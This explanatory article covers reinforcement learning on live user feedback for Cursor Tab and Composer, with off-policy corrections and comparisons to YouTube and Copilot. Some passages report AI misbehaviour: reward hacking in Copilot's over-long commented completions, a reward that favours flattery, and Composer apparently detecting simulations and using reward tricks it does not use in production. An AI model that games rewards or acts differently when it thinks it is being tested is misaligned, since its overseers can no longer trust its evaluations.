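# Retraining AI agents and reward models on live use, and why the data should come from the current model

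## The retraining loop and the on-policy condition

Reinforcement learning improves a model by scoring what it does and making the high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers mostly apply it before release, using simulated tasks or the judgments of paid raters, and then leave the model unchanged until the next major version. A few companies now also apply it after release. They record what the model does for real users, score it by how those users react, and train the next version on the scored records.

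Researchers call the model a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a chatbot, an action can be a single token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole reply; for a coding agent, it can be an edit or a command. A *trajectory* is the record of one episode of use, including the model's inputs, its actions and what followed. The *reward* is a number attached to an action or a trajectory, which training is meant to increase.

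The policy gradient, the usual way to compute an update from such records, requires records from the policy being updated. These are called *on-policy data*, while records from any other policy, such as last week's version, are *off-policy data*. Every update creates a new policy, so strictly speaking the records used for one update are off-policy for the next. To meet the condition, a developer has to release each new version to users before training can continue. This is why Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, releases new versions so quickly. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its code-completion model and collect the next batch of data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that it ships a new version of its coding agent, Composer,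 as often as every five hours.

### One turn of the loop

The loop starts when a developer serves a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model's weights, to users. While people work with it, the serving software logs trajectories. A useful log includes both the text and the probability that the policy gave to each action it took. The corrections described below need that probability, and recomputing it later in other software gives a slightly different value. The way logs are prepared for training can also change what the model learns. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, describe how preprocessing can split one episode into several training rows, so that weighting all rows equally gives extra influence to the episodes split into the most rows.

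Next the developer turns reactions into rewards. A user accepts a suggestion, taps a heart or writes an annoyed follow-up, and a rule maps that event to a number. The training software then updates the weights of either the policy or a *reward model*, which predicts how people would score an output. If the new checkpoint passes the *release gate*, a set of tests and decisions, the developer makes it the version that serves users, a step called *promotion*. The next round of logs comes from the promoted checkpoint, so mistakes carry over. For example, a reward rule that happens to favor flattery produces a more flattering model, whose logs then contain more flattery to reward.

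Existing training software supports testing much less well than it supports the rest of the loop. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models. All 14 had a mechanism for handling differences between the policy that produced the data and the policy being trained. Five had a mechanism for deciding whether to accept a new version, and none had one for auditing its risks, though a company can add such checks around the framework.

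### Two uses for a scored trajectory

Once a trajectory has a reward, the developer can use the pair to update the policy directly, as Cursor does with accepted and rejected code suggestions. Alternatively, the developer can train a reward model on many such pairs and use it to score new outputs while the policy trains without users. The reward model can score as many outputs as the developer generates, including those from a policy that no user has tried, whereas a real reaction scores only one.

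Where people have ranked two outputs, the standard loss for the reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. Each output *i* has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing p = eʳ turns this into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, training minimizes

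L = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ).

A reward model that scores the two answers equally has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every answer doesn't change it. These rewards therefore have no natural zero, which causes trouble once the data are off-policy.

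Live products seldom collect rankings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart emoji that users of the company's assistant attach to about 0.1% of messages. They assembled a million examples, raised the share of messages with hearts to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict the probability P that a message would get one. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −log P for a message with a heart and −log(1 − P) for a message without. This needs no pairs, but it treats every missing heart as a negative label, even though the user may simply not have bothered to leave one. Han and colleagues then trained new policies on the classifier's scores, together with scores from helpfulness and safety reward models trained on pairs ranked by experts. In an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to different versions and compares the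 outcomes, the policy with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline.

A reward model needs data that resemble the current policy's output, because its predictions are of little use on output unlike its training data. The data don't strictly have to be on-policy, since fitting a reward model is ordinary prediction and it remains true that a user liked a message whichever checkpoint wrote it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have to reassess the scoring as the policy's output shifts. They cite experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which refreshing the reward model could help, although recovery also depended on how the experimenters handled the policy and its training history.

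### The policy gradient theorem

Updating the policy directly is more demanding, for a reason that follows from a theorem. The policy has parameters θ and takes action a in situation s with probability π(a|s). Training needs ∇J, the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected reward J fastest. This seems impossible to compute, because changing θ alters both the choice made in each situation and which situations come up later. The second effect depends on the behavior of users and software, for which nobody has a formula.

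Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that

∇J = Σₛ d^π(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q^π(s, a).

Here d^π(s) measures how often situation s arises under π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in s and following π from then on. The gradient of d^π, which is intractable, does not appear.

The proof starts from the value of a situation, V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a). The product rule splits its gradient into a term with ∇π and a term with ∇Q. The immediate reward for an action does not depend on θ, so ∇Q reduces to the expected ∇V of the next situation, which splits the same way. Repeating the split leaves only ∇π terms, one for every situation π can reach, each weighted by how often π reaches it. These weights, d^π, account for the effect on later situations. The developer cannot calculate them, but running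 the policy produces situations in the right proportions.

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the sum over actions also becomes an average over the actions that the policy itself picks. For whole trajectories τ with total reward R(τ), the result is

∇J = E_{τ∼π} [ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

In practice, we estimate ∇J by running the policy, multiplying each trajectory's reward by the gradient of the log-probability of its actions, and averaging the results. The subscript τ∼π is the on-policy condition. The current policy determines which situations and actions enter the average and what reward follows, so data from another policy μ can differ in all three. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) state in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that the expectation is no longer ∇J when μ replaces π.

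### A worked example

A policy with one situation, two actions and one parameter shows how far off the update can be. Let π(A) = σ(θ), so the derivative of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) and that of log π(B) is −π(A). The current policy picks A 90% of the time, but the logged data come from an earlier version that picked A half the time. Action A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0.8, so a correct update should raise θ slightly.

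| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the current policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the earlier version | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.8 |
| Derivative of the log-probability | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Importance weight | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Averaging over the current policy's own choices gives the true gradient:

0.9 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × (−0.9) = 0.090 − 0.072 = **+0.018**.

Averaging over the log, as if nothing had changed, gives

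0.5 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.9) = 0.05 − 0.36 = **−0.31**.

The uncorrected estimate is about 17 times too large in magnitude and has the wrong sign, so following it makes the policy choose the better action less often. Collecting a million more records of the same kind would not help, because the estimate would only settle closer to −0.31.

The error comes from the part of the reward that both actions share. Both earn at least 0.8, and A earns an extra 0.2. In the log, the extra 0.2 contributes +0.01, which correctly favors A, but the shared 0.8 contributes −0.32, even though it has nothing to do with which action is better. Rewarding every action in a log equally amounts to imitating the policy that produced the log, so the shared part pulls the current policy back toward its predecessor's even split. With on-policy data, the shared part contributes zero.

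An *importance weight* repairs the estimate. It is the current policy's probability of an action divided by the probability under the policy that produced it: 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for B. Multiplying each logged term by its weight gives

0.5 × 1.8 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.9) = 0.090 − 0.072 = **+0.018**.

Another common technique is to subtract a *baseline*, a fixed number b, from every reward. With on-policy data, this changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its expected value, as Sutton and colleagues point out. With the stale log, it also changes the expected value, to −0.31 + 0.4b. Taking b = 0.9, the average reward in the log, gives +0.05, which has the right sign but is nearly three times too large. Taking b = 0.98, the average reward under the current policy, gives +0.082, which is even further off. Taking b = 0.82 would give the right value,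 but nobody could choose it without already knowing the true gradient.

### What the corrections cost

Importance weights are nearly a complete solution for single choices. For longer trajectories, the correct weight is the product of the weights of all the steps, and its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose an episode consists of ten choices like the one above. A logged episode with five A's and five B's has a weight of 0.006. An episode with ten A's has a weight of 357, but only one logged episode in 1,024 is like that, so the estimate depends heavily on a few rare episodes. The variance of the weight is about 140 at ten steps and nearly 20,000 at twenty. Cao and colleagues use the standard term for this growth, the curse of horizon, and regard weighting whole trajectories as impractical for language models, whose replies run to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

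Developers therefore usually weight each token separately instead of multiplying the weights together. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* when this is valid. If each token's weight is 1 + δ, with δ very small, the product of the weights is roughly 1 plus the sum of the δ's, so the token-by-token gradient is a first-order approximation of the true one. This approximation holds only while the two policies are close. In the example above, δ is +0.8 or −0.8, which is far too large.

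In theory, there is one alternative to the weights. Cao and colleagues proved that within a broad class of off-policy updates, only two designs can leave the best policy unchanged once training has reached it. One uses the trajectory weight. The other adds a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy and subtracts a suitable baseline. In the two-action case, suppose the reference policy picks A half the time, and the penalty subtracted from each reward is 0.091 times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's. At π(A) = 0.9, the penalized reward is 0.946 for both actions. Subtracting the average then leaves zero for each, whatever mix of A's and B's the log contains, so stale data can no longer push the policy away from its optimum.

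This guarantee is weaker than the one the weights provide, because away from the optimum the update still differs from the true gradient. The proof also assumes that each action fully determines the next situation, which is true when a model writes a reply token by token but not when a user answers it. Cao and colleagues note that with random transitions, the update generally no longer leaves the best policy unchanged.

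### Three gaps between training and serving

So far, the log has differed from current use only in the age of the policy that generated it. The usual measure of this age is *staleness*, the number of policy updates since the data was generated. Importance weights correct for staleness but add the variance just described.

The weights help much less when the logs come from different situations or users than the next version will face. A weight compares how likely the two policies are to take an action in a given situation. The product of the weights accounts for later situations that the policy's own earlier actions brought about, because it includes those actions, but it doesn't account for which users came or what they asked for. If the log comes from office programmers on weekdays and the next version will mostly serve hobbyists on a weekend, every weight can be correct and the estimate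 will still describe the wrong population. This is true even if the current policy produced the log.

The remaining gap comes from software. Companies usually generate outputs with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights, a *training-inference mismatch* that makes even brand-new data a little off-policy. Zheng and colleagues separate it from staleness by writing each token's importance weight as a product:

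(new policy, training software) / (old policy, serving software) = [(old policy, training software) / (old policy, serving software)] × [(new policy, training software) / (old policy, training software)].

The first bracket is the mismatch and the second is the staleness. Nothing in the formula represents a change of users.

### Compounding error

A change of situations does particular damage when the policy causes it. The classic analysis concerns imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a copy that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encountered. Over an episode of T steps, the guaranteed bound on its expected mistakes is T²ε rather than Tε, and on some problems the errors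 do grow with the square of the length. If an early mistake takes the car to the edge of the road, where the expert never drove, the copy has no training for what it sees there and may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen for one such case, a model that predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. For an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

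If ε is instead the error rate in the situations that the copy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. When the expert can get the car back on the road in a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T, the length of the episode. When the expert can't recover from a single mistake, u can grow with T too, and the bound loses its advantage.

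Ross and colleagues built the algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, on this result. It first trains a copy on the expert's recordings. Then the copy acts, and the expert labels every situation the copy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. A new copy trains on these labels and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The expert can keep partial control in early rounds, because a poor copy strays into situations that a better one will never reach. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one copy performs almost as well in the situations it reaches itself as the best single policy could have done across all the rounds. In the experiments, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

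DAgger keeps all its past data, which is its main difference from the policy gradient. It can do so because the expert's label for a situation is correct regardless of which policy led to it. A live product has no such expert, since a user who rejects a suggestion has scored the model's action but usually hasn't supplied the right one. Both methods favor fresh logs, but DAgger only needs the logs to cover the situations the current model encounters. This is a looser requirement than the policy gradient's, because last week's logs may cover today's situations quite well and still yield a badly biased gradient.

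### The argument for continual learning

In the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that many products should keep learning after release. They call a deployment *measurable* when the agent lacks the capacity or resources to find the best policy for its environment but still receives a reward signal once deployed. They say every measurable deployment meets Abel and colleagues' definition of a continual reinforcement learning problem, one in which "the best agents never stop learning". They reason that no policy such an agent can reach is best in every situation it will encounter, and the reward signal shows where its current policy falls short, so an agent that keeps using the signal will outperform one that has stopped. The argument doesn't apply to a checkers program that has solved the game, because it has nothing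 left to learn.

Their argument is based on four sources of change after release. First, the agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. Second, the world changes independently of the agent, through seasons, wear and new software libraries. Third, operators and regulators revise what they want from the system. Fourth, any finite period of training leaves out some situations that the agent will later meet.

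Their best example of the first source is Lyft, the ride-hailing company. Its matching system assigns drivers to riders, and each assignment moves a driver across town, which affects every later choice. In 2021 Lyft deployed a version that updated its value estimates from live results, and by the company's figures this added more than $30 million in revenue a year. The Lyft team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the global rollout they ran extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between policies in production and compare the results.

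The argument is persuasive about frozen policies, but it supports fast releases less than it may seem to. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of continual learning, and object mainly that people, not the agent, decide when it happens. They attribute Cursor's short cycle to its choice of the policy gradient, not to anything in the environment that requires updates every two hours. A company could accept the whole thesis and still retrain once a month with a method that tolerates older data. Behdin and colleagues also limit the thesis to cases where the reward signal "can be trusted", and a tap on a heart or an accepted suggestion does not obviously qualify.

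They address the safety objection that a fixed policy can be tested exhaustively before release and a changing one cannot. They reply that fixed policies are not safe either, since these decay as the world changes or need people to intervene, and they recommend continuous monitoring with a fallback policy in reserve. This is right about a policy left alone for years, but it does not show that a stream of lightly tested checkpoints is safer than a slower series of well-tested ones. That depends on how fast the environment changes compared with how long a proper test takes. If the programming libraries that a coding assistant uses change from month to month, keeping up with them leaves weeks to test each version, while the on-policy condition leaves only hours.

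## Cursor Tab: a code-completion model trained on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor. If its confidence is high enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing Tab. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that the system handled over 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million per release cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours if requests arrive evenly.

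Cursor wanted to show fewer unwanted suggestions, because they distract people from their work. More accurate predictions solve only part of this problem, since the code often contains too little information to predict what its author will do next. Cursor needed a way to teach the model to recognize these cases and suggest nothing.

### The threshold reward

Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with a simple reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

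0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing nothing gives a reward of 0, so a suggestion is worth showing only when p exceeds 25%. One acceptance offsets three rejections. For a different threshold c, the reward would be 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection, which gives an expected reward of p − c.

The reward has to penalize rejected suggestions. If an acceptance earned 1 and everything else earned 0, showing a suggestion could never score worse than showing nothing, so the model would maximize its reward by suggesting something at every keystroke.

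Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for the possibility of jumping to other places in the code and suggesting more edits there. The model doesn't have to output an estimate of p in either version. Jackson and colleagues presume that it forms one internally, or at least learns whether a suggestion falls above or below the threshold.

### Copilot's separate filter

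GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, used a second model to decide when to make suggestions. Parth Thakkar (2022), in *copilot internals*, reverse-engineered the Copilot extension and found that this model was a logistic regression with 11 inputs, including the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. An opening parenthesis raised the score and a closing one lowered it, which makes sense because code that ends in a closing parenthesis is more likely to be complete. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't send a request to the code model. Jackson and colleagues guess that GitHub trained this model to predict acceptance. GitHub (2023) reports that a small model of this kind, running on the user's machine, reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%.

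A filter like this takes little compute, and developers can train it on old logs because it makes an ordinary prediction. They can also change its threshold without retraining. But Copilot's filter ran before the code model had written a suggestion, so it couldn't distinguish a good suggestion from a bad one at the same spot. No filter can improve the suggestions themselves, either. Cursor wanted to use what the Tab model had already learned about code, so it trained that model to avoid making bad suggestions, using the policy gradient, which needs on-policy data.

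Training the threshold into the model also makes it harder to suit different users. Some Copilot users asked for fewer suggestions and others for more. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026) conclude in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* that no single default could satisfy everyone. Copilot now offers three modes.

### Why Cursor redeploys instead of reusing old logs

Logs from an older version of the model do little harm to the decision whether to show a suggestion. Suppose that at some point in the code, the model shows either one particular suggestion or nothing. Because showing nothing earns zero reward, training on old logs still changes the model in the right direction, though by the wrong amount. The model becomes more likely to show the suggestion if p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%, and less likely if p is below 25%.

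The choice between two suggestions is more vulnerable. Suppose users would accept suggestion X 60% of the time and suggestion Y 50% of the time. Both have a positive expected reward, so, as in the earlier worked example, training on a log from a version that showed Y more often can push the model toward Y, even though X is better.

Cursor avoids this by collecting fresh data from each new checkpoint. This is practical because users usually accept or reject a suggestion within seconds, and Cursor has enough users to supply a large batch of data in under two hours.

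### YouTube's alternative: reweighting other policies' logs

YouTube faced the same bias under conditions that ruled out Cursor's solution. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender trained with the policy gradient to choose among millions of videos. The recommender was one of many systems that nominated videos for the home page and the side panel. Its training data included the choices of other recommenders, many of them outside the team's control, and the model was updated many times between releases. The reward also arrived slowly because it added up a user's activity over the following 4 to 10 hours.

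Chen and colleagues simulated training on an old policy's log with and without importance weights, which correct for how often the old policy chose each item. There are ten items, and item *i* earns a reward of *i*. The old policy favors the worst items, choosing item *i* with probability (11 − *i*)/55. Without the weights, training ends at a policy that chooses each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the log. This policy picks items 5 and 6 most often and the best item only 4.5% of the time. Its average reward is 5.5, compared with 4 for the old policy and 10 for always picking the best item. With the weights, training finds the best item.

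The weights depend on the probability that the old policies gave to each recommended video. YouTube's logs didn't contain this probability, so the team trained a second output layer on the same network to estimate it from the logged choices. To limit the variance, they kept only the weight for the current choice, which added a small bias, much as developers of language models do with single tokens. They also capped the weights at e³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to e⁵, or about 148, the time users spent watching fell by 0.52%, possibly because the model overfitted to a few videos that had done well by chance.

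In a live A/B test, the corrected model nominated far more videos that the uncorrected one had rarely chosen. The share of nominations from outside the top ranks nearly tripled. Users viewed 0.53% more videos, but their watch time did not change significantly.

A further change did increase watching time. The standard correction trains a policy to find the single best video, but a YouTube page shows several. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the policy's probability of choosing the video and K is the number of videos it draws for a page. This factor is close to K for a video the policy rarely chooses and falls toward zero as the video becomes likely to appear on the page, which leaves room for others. With K = 16, the change raised watching time by 0.85% over the standard correction.

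Recommender researchers are still developing this approach. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the weights over several steps for a system that learns only from existing logs.

Cursor could probably use weights more easily than YouTube did, because it runs the model that makes the suggestions and can record the probabilities directly. The weights would still become noisy for suggestions with many tokens. Jackson and colleagues report no comparison between the two approaches, so it is unclear how much Cursor gains from a two-hour cycle over, for example, a daily release with reweighted data.

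### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

Jackson and colleagues report that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher accept rate. If both models received the same number of requests, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

The benefit is therefore mostly fewer interruptions. Cursor doesn't give the accept rate itself, but if users of the old model accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, with the new model they would see 79 and accept about 25. Rejections would fall from 75 to 54. This helps people who find rejected suggestions distracting, but it doesn't show that Tab wrote more of their code. Cursor doesn't report whether the length of accepted suggestions changed.

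The result is still better than filtering the old model's suggestions could have achieved. A perfect filter that removed 21% of suggestions, and only ones users would have rejected, would raise the accept rate by 27%. A real filter would also remove some that users would have accepted. Some of the new model's suggestions were therefore probably better than the old model's, not just better timed. It is uncertain how much of this improvement came from training on live use, because Jackson and colleagues don't say how they compared the models or what else differed between them.

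For comparison, in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*, GitHub reports A/B tests of three releases of a model that, like Tab, predicts the next edit. The last column below is the product of the changes in the two preceding columns.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
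| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The results of GitHub's May and November releases look much like Cursor's, with about a fifth to a quarter fewer suggestions and roughly the same number of acceptances. But GitHub doesn't describe any training on live acceptances. It first trained on editing sessions recorded by internal volunteers, and later added reinforcement learning with scores from a large reasoning model. A company can evidently get this kind of improvement without releasing a checkpoint every two hours, though GitHub's process was far slower. Over the summer it tested nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the May model.

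Cognition, which makes the competing editor Windsurf, objects to the accept rate as a measure of success. Its *Windsurf Tab v2* points out that a developer can raise the rate by making the model suggest less often, until it offers only the most obvious edits. Cognition kept the frequency of predictions constant and tried to increase the total amount of code the model helps people write. Cognition reports an average of 54% more characters per prediction at the same accept rate.

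This criticism applies more to Cursor's headline figure than to its training, because the threshold reward does not maximize the accept rate. If a model's average accept rate were above 60%, withholding a suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance would raise that average but lose an expected reward of 0.35.

### What acceptance leaves out

People often accept a suggestion and then rewrite or delete it. A reward based only on whether the user presses Tab counts this as a success. Thakkar found that the Copilot extension checked whether accepted code was still there after 15 seconds, 30 seconds, and 2, 5 and 10 minutes. It counted the code as still present if the user had changed fewer than half of its words. Even the ten-minute check would fit within Cursor's two-hour cycle, so the cycle alone doesn't force Cursor to rely on the user's first reaction.

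GitHub concluded that acceptance was too narrow a target. Its article *The road to better completions* explains that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible accept rate, which could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to optimize also for the number of characters that users accept and keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning produced overly long completions with too many comments. This was a case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. GitHub responded by penalizing unnecessary comments.

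Acceptance data also provides no information about suggestions that the model never shows. If the model wrongly learns to show nothing in some situation, its reward there is always zero, and the policy gradient can correct the mistake only if the model still occasionally makes a suggestion there by chance. Chen and colleagues tested the value of such randomness at YouTube by giving 5% of users recommendations sampled from the model's probabilities, instead of always the top choices, and including the results in training. Watching time in that group rose by 0.07%, a small but statistically significant gain.

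The code that users type themselves could fill part of this gap. Thakkar found that Copilot captured the surrounding code 30 seconds after each acceptance or rejection, and he suspected that GitHub used these snapshots for training. After a rejection, the snapshot may contain the edit the user wanted, which cannot be inferred from a reward of −0.25. A model developer could also collect snapshots where the model showed no suggestion.

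### RLinf-Online and the move to agents

In October 2025 the developers of RLinf, an open-source reinforcement learning framework, published RLinf-Online, a reproduction of Cursor's method. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how they modified Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report whether users accept its suggestions. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab within ten seconds, and as rejected if the user makes another edit first or the time runs out. The reports go to a training program, which updates the model and sends the new weights back to the service that generates the suggestions.

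The developers updated the model with a version of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. They ruled out GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular alternative that compares several answers to the same prompt, because a live request yields only one answer and one reaction.

The developers had too few users to train on live feedback, so for the published result they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score completions from 0 to 10. They used about 3,000 Python examples for training and 1,000 for testing. Training raised the average test score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.532 to 6.897. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.545 without this training.

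This shows that the small model learned to produce code that DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly. Since the same judge supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, part of the gain may reflect that judge's particular scoring patterns, which the larger model wasn't trained to match. The test also scored a completion for every prompt, so it couldn't measure whether the model had learned when to suggest nothing, which was the main purpose of Cursor's reward. RLinf's current instructions, *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, cover training on live acceptances and rejections but report no results from it.

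Cursor found the method "highly effective" on Tab, according to Jackson and colleagues, and has since extended it to its coding agent, Composer. Cursor's users have also shifted toward agents. In March 2025 it had about 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users, but by February 2026, according to Truell in *The third era of AI software development*, it had twice as many agent users as Tab users.

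## Cursor Composer: a coding agent with a new checkpoint every five hours

Composer searches a project, reads files, runs commands and edits code, often over dozens of turns, before its user judges the result. The user has far more work to judge than with a Tab suggestion and responds later, though usually within an hour. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions, a method they call real-time RL (reinforcement learning).

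### The five-hour cycle

A cycle begins with the current checkpoint serving people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. Code in the editor records how they respond, and a data pipeline turns billions of tokens from these sessions into rewards. The training software then updates all of the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites and deploys it if they show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

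Billions of tokens contain relatively few judgments. If a session takes 100,000 tokens, a billion tokens come from only 10,000 sessions, whereas Tab handles tens of millions of requests per cycle. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy even with on-policy data and that they need large batches to make progress.

Cursor keeps the details of its reward secret. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said only that Cursor looks for signs that the user was "happy or sad" with what the model produced. Cursor has been more open about how it tests changes to its *harness*, the software that gives the model its prompts and tools. Heule and Katz describe two measures in *Continually improving our agent harness*. The "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in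 the user's code after fixed intervals. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. The training reward may well resemble these measures, but Cursor hasn't confirmed this.

Both measures infer satisfaction from behavior. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company All Hands AI, describes a method for comparing agents that trains a model to predict users' own ratings, then combines the real and predicted ratings. Even a modest number of explicit ratings would let a developer check whether the inferences from behavior are right.

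The evaluation suites include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' sessions. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which yields a realistic task with a known solution. The requests are short and often ambiguous, so an AI grader scores the answers. Jain also says that experiments on live traffic catch regressions that the offline suites miss, such as code that looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the developer. In a five-hour cycle that relies on the offline suites, users are the first to encounter such regressions.

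### Why Cursor trains on live use

Cursor uses live data mainly because people are hard to simulate. An AI developer can reproduce the computer quite well by giving the model a real codebase on a virtual machine. It is much harder to reproduce the person who writes a vague request, changes their mind halfway through and dislikes a solution that passes every test. Other researchers train models to play the user, but Jackson and colleagues object that any error in the simulated user becomes an error in the training.

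Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes detect when it is in a simulation, and that it then earns a higher reward with tricks it doesn't use in production. Training on real sessions removes this difference.

Jackson and colleagues give a separate argument for releasing every few hours. They say that off-policy data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. For example, suppose that Composer's explanations average 300 words and users would prefer 200. In a log from this version, shorter explanations earn higher rewards, so an update makes them shorter. Once the average reaches 200 words, a new log would show no benefit from cutting further. But shorter explanations still earn higher rewards in the old log, so training on it again would bring the average down to 150 words. Jackson and colleagues report no experiment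 that measures how large this effect is for Composer, or how stale the data would have to be to cause trouble.

### Simulated training for Composer 2

Cursor adds live training to a much larger amount of simulated training. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, trained it further on code, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Each session ran on a virtual machine with the same kinds of tools as the real product, connected to a copy of Cursor's backend. The reward depended on whether the code was correct and concise and followed good engineering practice.

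| | Simulated training | Live training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Checks on the solution and the model's behavior | Users' reactions |
| Attempts per request | A group of fixed size | One |
| Time per update | 5 to 15 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Age of the data | Often slightly stale | From the current checkpoint |
| Cost of a bad attempt | Computing time | A user's time |

Repeated attempts at the same task separate the quality of an attempt from the difficulty of the task. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the model makes 16 attempts at each task. If 14 attempts at an easy task succeed, the average is 0.875, and each success scores 0.125 above it. If only two attempts at a hard task succeed, each success scores 0.875 above the average and has seven times as much influence. The live signal is so noisy partly because a live request gives only one attempt and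 one reaction, which don't show whether a user was satisfied because the request was easy or because the model did unusually well.

Many developers also divide these differences by their standard deviation within the group. Cursor doesn't, because dividing can greatly magnify trivial differences. If all 16 attempts solve the task and half of them score 0.01 higher for style, the division turns that 0.01 into a gap of 2, the same gap as in a group split evenly between success and failure.

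Cursor added several rewards for behavior, including penalties for creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. During training, the model began to put long chains of reasoning into code comments, and it sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor noticed such habits by monitoring the training and occasionally added rewards to correct them. It also penalized effort with the formula

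C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort costs (1 + kx)^(−q). With k = 1 and q = 0.5, this cost falls from 1 at the start to 0.1 after 99 units. The model therefore has a strong incentive to finish easy tasks quickly, but can keep working on hard ones at little extra cost.

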